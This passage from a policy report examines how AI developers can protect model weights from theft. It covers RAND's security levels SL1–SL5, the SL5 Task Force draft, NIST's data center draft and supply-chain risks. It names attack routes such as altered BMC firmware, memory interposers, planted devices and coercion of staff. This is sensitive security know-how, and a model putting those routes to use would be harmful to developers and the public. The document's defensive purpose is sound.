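None of the references includes an estimate of how capable a developer's likely attacker is. CAPEC-522 lists a high level of skill as a requirement but not which attackers have it. NIST expects the organization to make that judgment. Users can record in SoT that spies have targeted a supplier, but it doesn't include an estimate of what those spies could do. A developer would need something like RAND's grades of attacker to decide whether altered firmware is a realistic threat.

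The developer also has to consider which servers will have access to the weights. Two identical machines from the same shipment would get the same CAPEC pattern and, if the assessor looked only at the supplier, the same SoT score, even though one might run routine tests while the other receives the key that decrypts the company's best model. Under SP 800-161, the developer can use the second machine's operational plan to record that difference and justify reading the machine's BMC firmware before it receives the key.

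## Protections required and protections in place

RAND sorts attackers of AI models into five grades of operational capacity, from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5), and describes a security level meant to stop each grade (SL1 to SL5). Each level includes everything required at the levels below it and generally adds defenses against the attack vectors that its attackers, but not weaker ones, could plausibly use.

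The first two security levels, SL1 and SL2, offer little protection against a skilled attacker near the machines. SL1 relies on the physical security of cloud companies' data centers. SL2 adds guards, visitor logs, disk encryption and a rule that weights stay on servers instead of local devices, but it does not cover insiders.

### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 require

SL3 is meant to protect against criminal groups and insiders, such as disgruntled employees. SL4 covers the standard operations of leading state groups, which can carry out more than 100 a year. SL5 covers the few operations that a leading state prioritizes most.

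| Level | Measure | Route it blocks | What stays open, or who needs trusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Guarded or locked data centers | Break-ins | The guards, and anyone with permission to enter |
| SL3 | Sweeps for intruders and unauthorized devices | Planted computers and sensors | Implants inside approved equipment |
| SL3 | Security-minded hardware sourcing | Counterfeits from doubtful sellers | Interdiction between a good supplier and the site |
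| SL4 | Confidential computing | Administrators or hackers reading weights from main memory | Memory interposers, and the chip maker's keys |
| SL4 | Hardware limits on output | Copying a whole model over the network | Stolen keys, and drives that someone carries out |
| SL4 | Bans on devices near the weights | Phones, portable drives and modems | Equipment the operator has approved |
| SL4 | Source-code audits of hardware | Flaws and backdoors in firmware | The auditor, and any change after the audit |
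| SL5 | Supervised access for everyone | A lone insider or repair technician | Two people working together |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network | Remote control of an implant | Drives and people that cross the boundary |
| SL5 | Formal verification of key components | Errors in the verified design | Changes at the factory |
| SL5 | Strict limits on hardware suppliers | Front companies and unreliable manufacturers | The few remaining suppliers, and delivery |

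Regular sweeps might have found the Raspberry Pi in the Indonesian bank much sooner, but they are much less likely to find a chip soldered inside a server.

Audits and formal verification also cover only the version of the design or code that was checked. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design meets its specification, would not detect the processor trojan that Dorschel and colleagues simulated if the attacker swapped the cells in the layout after the proof was complete. An audit of BMC source code provides little assurance about a particular server unless someone confirms that its chip contains the audited version.

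Hardware limits on output cap how fast data can leave, even if an attacker controls the software. Suppose a developer wants the theft of a one-terabyte model to take at least a year:

**maximum rate = 10¹² bytes / 31.5 million seconds ≈ 32 kilobytes per second**

At about four bytes of text per token, that allows 8,000 tokens per second, enough to give 160 users 50 tokens per second each. This would be enough for a small research team but not for a public chatbot. An encryption key is so small that it could still be sent out almost instantly.

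RAND's experts argued heatedly about these caps. Some called them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Based on the arithmetic, which view is right seems to depend largely on how many people the model serves.

RAND also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 50% chance of defeating each layer, the chance of defeating them all would fall from 25% at SL3 to about 6% at SL4 and 0.4% at SL5. As with the stages of a kill chain, this holds only if the layers are truly independent, and an altered BMC could defeat several at once.

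In the running example, SL3's regular comparison with a known-good configuration could expose the altered BMC, provided the comparison covers BMC firmware and uses the manufacturer's version as the reference. At SL4, confidential computing would make it harder for the BMC to read the weights. At SL5, an isolated network would cut the implant off from the attacker, who would then need another way to collect a stolen key, and supervised access would make a return visit difficult. The higher levels offer more chances to stop the theft after a tampered server arrives, but they do not guarantee that the operator will notice the tampering.

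### RAND's two judgments on SL5

In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible." It did not think off-the-shelf products and standard practices could protect an internet-connected system from a determined, capable state. Some of the necessary equipment still needed development, and RAND thought AI developers would probably need help from the national security community.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is more optimistic. It proposes SL5 facilities for running trained models and says they "can be built today with proven technologies." The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. RAND recommends these facilities for national security and emergency response.

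The new judgment is narrower, covering purpose-built facilities for running finished models. These can give up conveniences that researchers need when they train and modify models. A feasible design does not mean that any AI developer has built such a facility, but it does mean that RAND's 2024 statement is no longer a good reason to dismiss SL5 as unattainable for every use.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

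The most detailed public proposal for reaching SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that began in March 2025. It brings together security staff from AI developers, government specialists and data center companies. The group wants developers to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Anything that takes longer to build must therefore be in place beforehand.

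*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) focuses on these slow items. The March draft, version 0.1, adds requirements to NIST's SP 800-53 controls. Its assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

The building requirements draw on ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive information. The main physical measures are:

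- **Entry:** People pass through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors. At least two authorized people must be present inside, and visitors and vendors need a continuous escort.
- **Construction:** Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken enclosure, without windows unless safety codes require them.
- **Signals:** Shielding blocks radio emissions, separate power equipment hides patterns in electricity use, and wireless devices are forbidden.
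- **Racks:** Servers that process the most sensitive models sit in enclosures that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, which lets through one ten-billionth of their power.

The draft also sets alarm response times of five minutes for sensitive material kept in the open and 15 minutes for material in approved containers. In the hypothetical break-in described earlier, guards responding within five minutes would have arrived in time even if the first alarm had come from the server hall door.

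These measures would address many of the break-ins and signal leaks for which there is public evidence, and would keep most planted devices that use radio from communicating with the outside. The two-person rule is less certain to stop an attacker who coerces staff, as the Chicago robbers reportedly did, because the attacker could threaten both people.

Weights would stay in a "weight enclave", an isolated part of the network within one building. A hardware cap would limit how much data could leave the enclave over the network, and larger transfers would have to be shipped on encrypted drives. An attacker could intercept the drives, but would also need the key to read the weights.

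The draft is less specific about supply chains. For many supplier controls, Thiergart and colleagues refer developers to NIST's SP 800-161. They call for lists of approved manufacturers, contract terms that reach subcontractors, and inspections that may include X-rays and electrical tests. They also want developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. Testing a sample can reveal a security feature that fails on every chip, but it may easily miss a single altered unit.

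The draft sets specific rules for startup checks and firmware protection on accelerators. It leaves startup checks on other components to existing frameworks and the developer's own policies, so a developer would need to look elsewhere for detailed requirements on the BMC in the running example.

Thiergart and colleagues leave some of the draft's most important questions open. They are unsure whether private companies can vet employees well enough without government help, or whether accelerators with the necessary protections will be available in time. The draft also allows a company's own security chief to certify a site, and they ask how much assurance that provides. An outside accreditor would have less reason to overlook a defect that is expensive to fix.

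### Government work on AI data centers

The US government's AI Action Plan calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The clearest result so far is *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a voluntary draft that NIST published in July. NIST took comments until September 25, so the draft may change.

The draft covers the computing environment but leaves the site perimeter, building, supply chain and personnel to a separate initiative, so it gives no guidance on preventing break-ins or verifying shipments. NIST's announcement of a workshop listed facility construction, supply chains, and physical and personnel security among its topics. The workshop agenda (NIST, 2026) included talks on the SL5 Task Force's proposal, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework for an AI data center security standard. Work is therefore under way, but the talks do not impose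 any requirements.

Guo and Tomlinson rank firmware tampering among the most significant threats to AI data centers. They recommend hardware roots of trust and confidential computing, which they describe as protecting data even from the data center's operator. This overstates the protection that current server processors provide, because an operator can attach a memory interposer.

The draft is voluntary, but regulators could still come to expect companies to follow it. In discussing the draft, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that over more than a decade, NIST's security publications have become part of regulatory expectations. It also reports that agencies are banning certain foreign-made equipment used in data centers. These bans can remove risky suppliers, but they do not protect approved servers during shipping.

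The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards rarely recommend enough protection against signal leakage for unclassified facilities. It also warns that they give too little attention to checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training so they can recover from a failure. A thief who steals a checkpoint from a poorly protected drive may not need to access the servers that run the finished model.

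### What chip and cloud companies provide

Developers cannot meet some SL5 requirements alone, because the protections must be built into the chip. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to control access to their own memory, encrypt traffic between chips and resist physical tampering wherever weights are unencrypted. A chip might, for example, erase its secrets when it detects tampering.

Current products fall short of the required protections. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on protections in the main processor to isolate memory and verify code, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. This dependence makes the TEE.fail attacks on main processors more significant for AI systems. Because physical attacks are excluded, a developer who wants tamper resistance has to ask for something chip makers do not generally promise.

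Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, offers a possible way to protect an accelerator's memory even if the host is compromised. It removes the host's main processor from the components that the system has to trust. It also checks that the accelerator performs tasks in an approved order, because an attacker who controls the host might combine several permitted operations to leak data. The accelerator and its manufacturer still have to be trustworthy.

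Server makers and cloud companies already support some hardware assurance, such as the signed factory records in NIST's demonstration and the location check that Rezabek and colleagues built on Google Cloud servers. Both methods still require trusting the company that vouches for the machine.

### What developers promise

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Both of these early commitments link a model's risks to the protections it should receive. RAND noted in 2024 that the policies of this kind available at the time often defined their levels by the attackers a developer should resist, but had not yet set out concrete plans for security measures.

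Developers' security promises are hard to compare if they specify the attacker but not the routes of attack. RAND puts criminal groups and insiders in the same grade because defending against them takes similar investment, but the necessary measures only partly overlap. If one developer promised to stop criminals but not its own employees, and another promised to stop both, the second would need much stricter control over people who already have permission to enter the server hall.

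A commitment only to SL3 also leaves out some advanced attacks. RAND identified eight attack vectors that were probably infeasible for its three lower grades of attacker but feasible for at least one of the top two. A useful commitment would specify whether it covers state operations, physical entry and altered hardware, and whether it applies to rented servers as well as the developer's own.

Developers have helped with the SL5 work. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, but say that those named do not necessarily endorse the whole document. Their participation is evidence of interest in SL5, but it does not commit either company to build the facilities or buy the hardware that the draft describes.

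Independent checks matter because outsiders have little other information about a developer's protections. From SL3 upward, RAND's benchmark includes penetration testing of physical access and an elite outside team with access to the system's design. A developer could have such a team try to enter a server room, connect an unauthorized device and get a modified server accepted on delivery. Certification that covers only software controls would not involve testing any of those routes.

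A lack of reported thefts is weak assurance. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by IAPS, a US policy institute, says that most AI companies are not required to report security incidents. It cites a 2023 breach at OpenAI that the company did not report to the authorities because it believed the attacker acted alone and had no ties to a foreign government. OpenAI may have been right, but outsiders could not examine its reasoning at the time.

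### The dispute over cost

RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some believed SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could significantly hinder the most capable states. SL4 and SL5 would waste money and slow research if the first group is right, and developers who adopted them could still lose the weights if the second is.

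Experts particularly disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to reduce the number to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests a compromise in which researchers use the model through a restricted interface, so that many people can work with it but few can copy it. This reduces the disruption to research, although the people who maintain the interface and the hardware still need careful supervision.

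Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, found a similar divide in protecting research techniques. The lowest two levels of protection impose little burden. The top two, which include shielded facilities, government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel, would probably change how a company operates and might require government help. Techniques are harder to contain than weights because people can pass them on in conversation, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to interfere with work more than protecting weights alone would.

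Partial protection may still be worthwhile. IFP, a US policy institute that has proposed government action toward SL5, argues that each of its recommendations would improve security even if adopted alone. RAND warns that strength against one category of attack does not make up for weakness against another. These claims are compatible, since a locked rack may stop a burglar but leave the weights exposed to a state that controls the hardware supplier.

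For SL5, RAND calls for hardware from the developer itself or an extremely reliable source. This is especially hard to achieve because AI developers rely on a few chip designers and manufacturers. IAPS adds that data centers depend on some components made in China, and it recommends that governments map those dependencies and move production to more trusted places. Moving production would reduce China's opportunities for tampering, but the new factories would need scrutiny too.

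Adding suppliers helps in some parts of a system and can hurt in others. Thiergart and colleagues want two network encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other, on every link between sites. Suppose each manufacturer has an independent 10% chance of being compromised:

| Arrangement | What exposes the data | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two encryption devices in sequence | Compromise of both manufacturers | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% |
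| Two brands of accelerator, each running the full model | Compromise of either manufacturer | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% |

Using two suppliers for machines that each hold a complete copy of the weights may protect a developer from shortages, but it gives a thief two chances to find a compromised supplier. Supplier diversity therefore protects layered equipment much better than it protects these machines.

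Rapid data center construction also makes hardware harder to secure. Guo and Tomlinson say that intense demand has shortened innovation cycles and produced a hardware supply chain that is "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured." A developer rushing to open a data center has less time to inspect deliveries and, when replacements are scarce, will find it harder to reject a server that arrives late or damaged.

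Security work can also take longer than the construction schedule allows. Chip designers have to include tamper protection before they send a design to the factory, so a buyer cannot add it to finished accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues say that developers cannot add the necessary facility features at short notice. A developer that is unsure whether it will need SL5 could still include shielding and controlled entrances in a new building, and postpone the restrictions on researchers until it has a model that justifies them. The developer might never recover the cost of these features, but they would cost much less than rebuilding a working data center.
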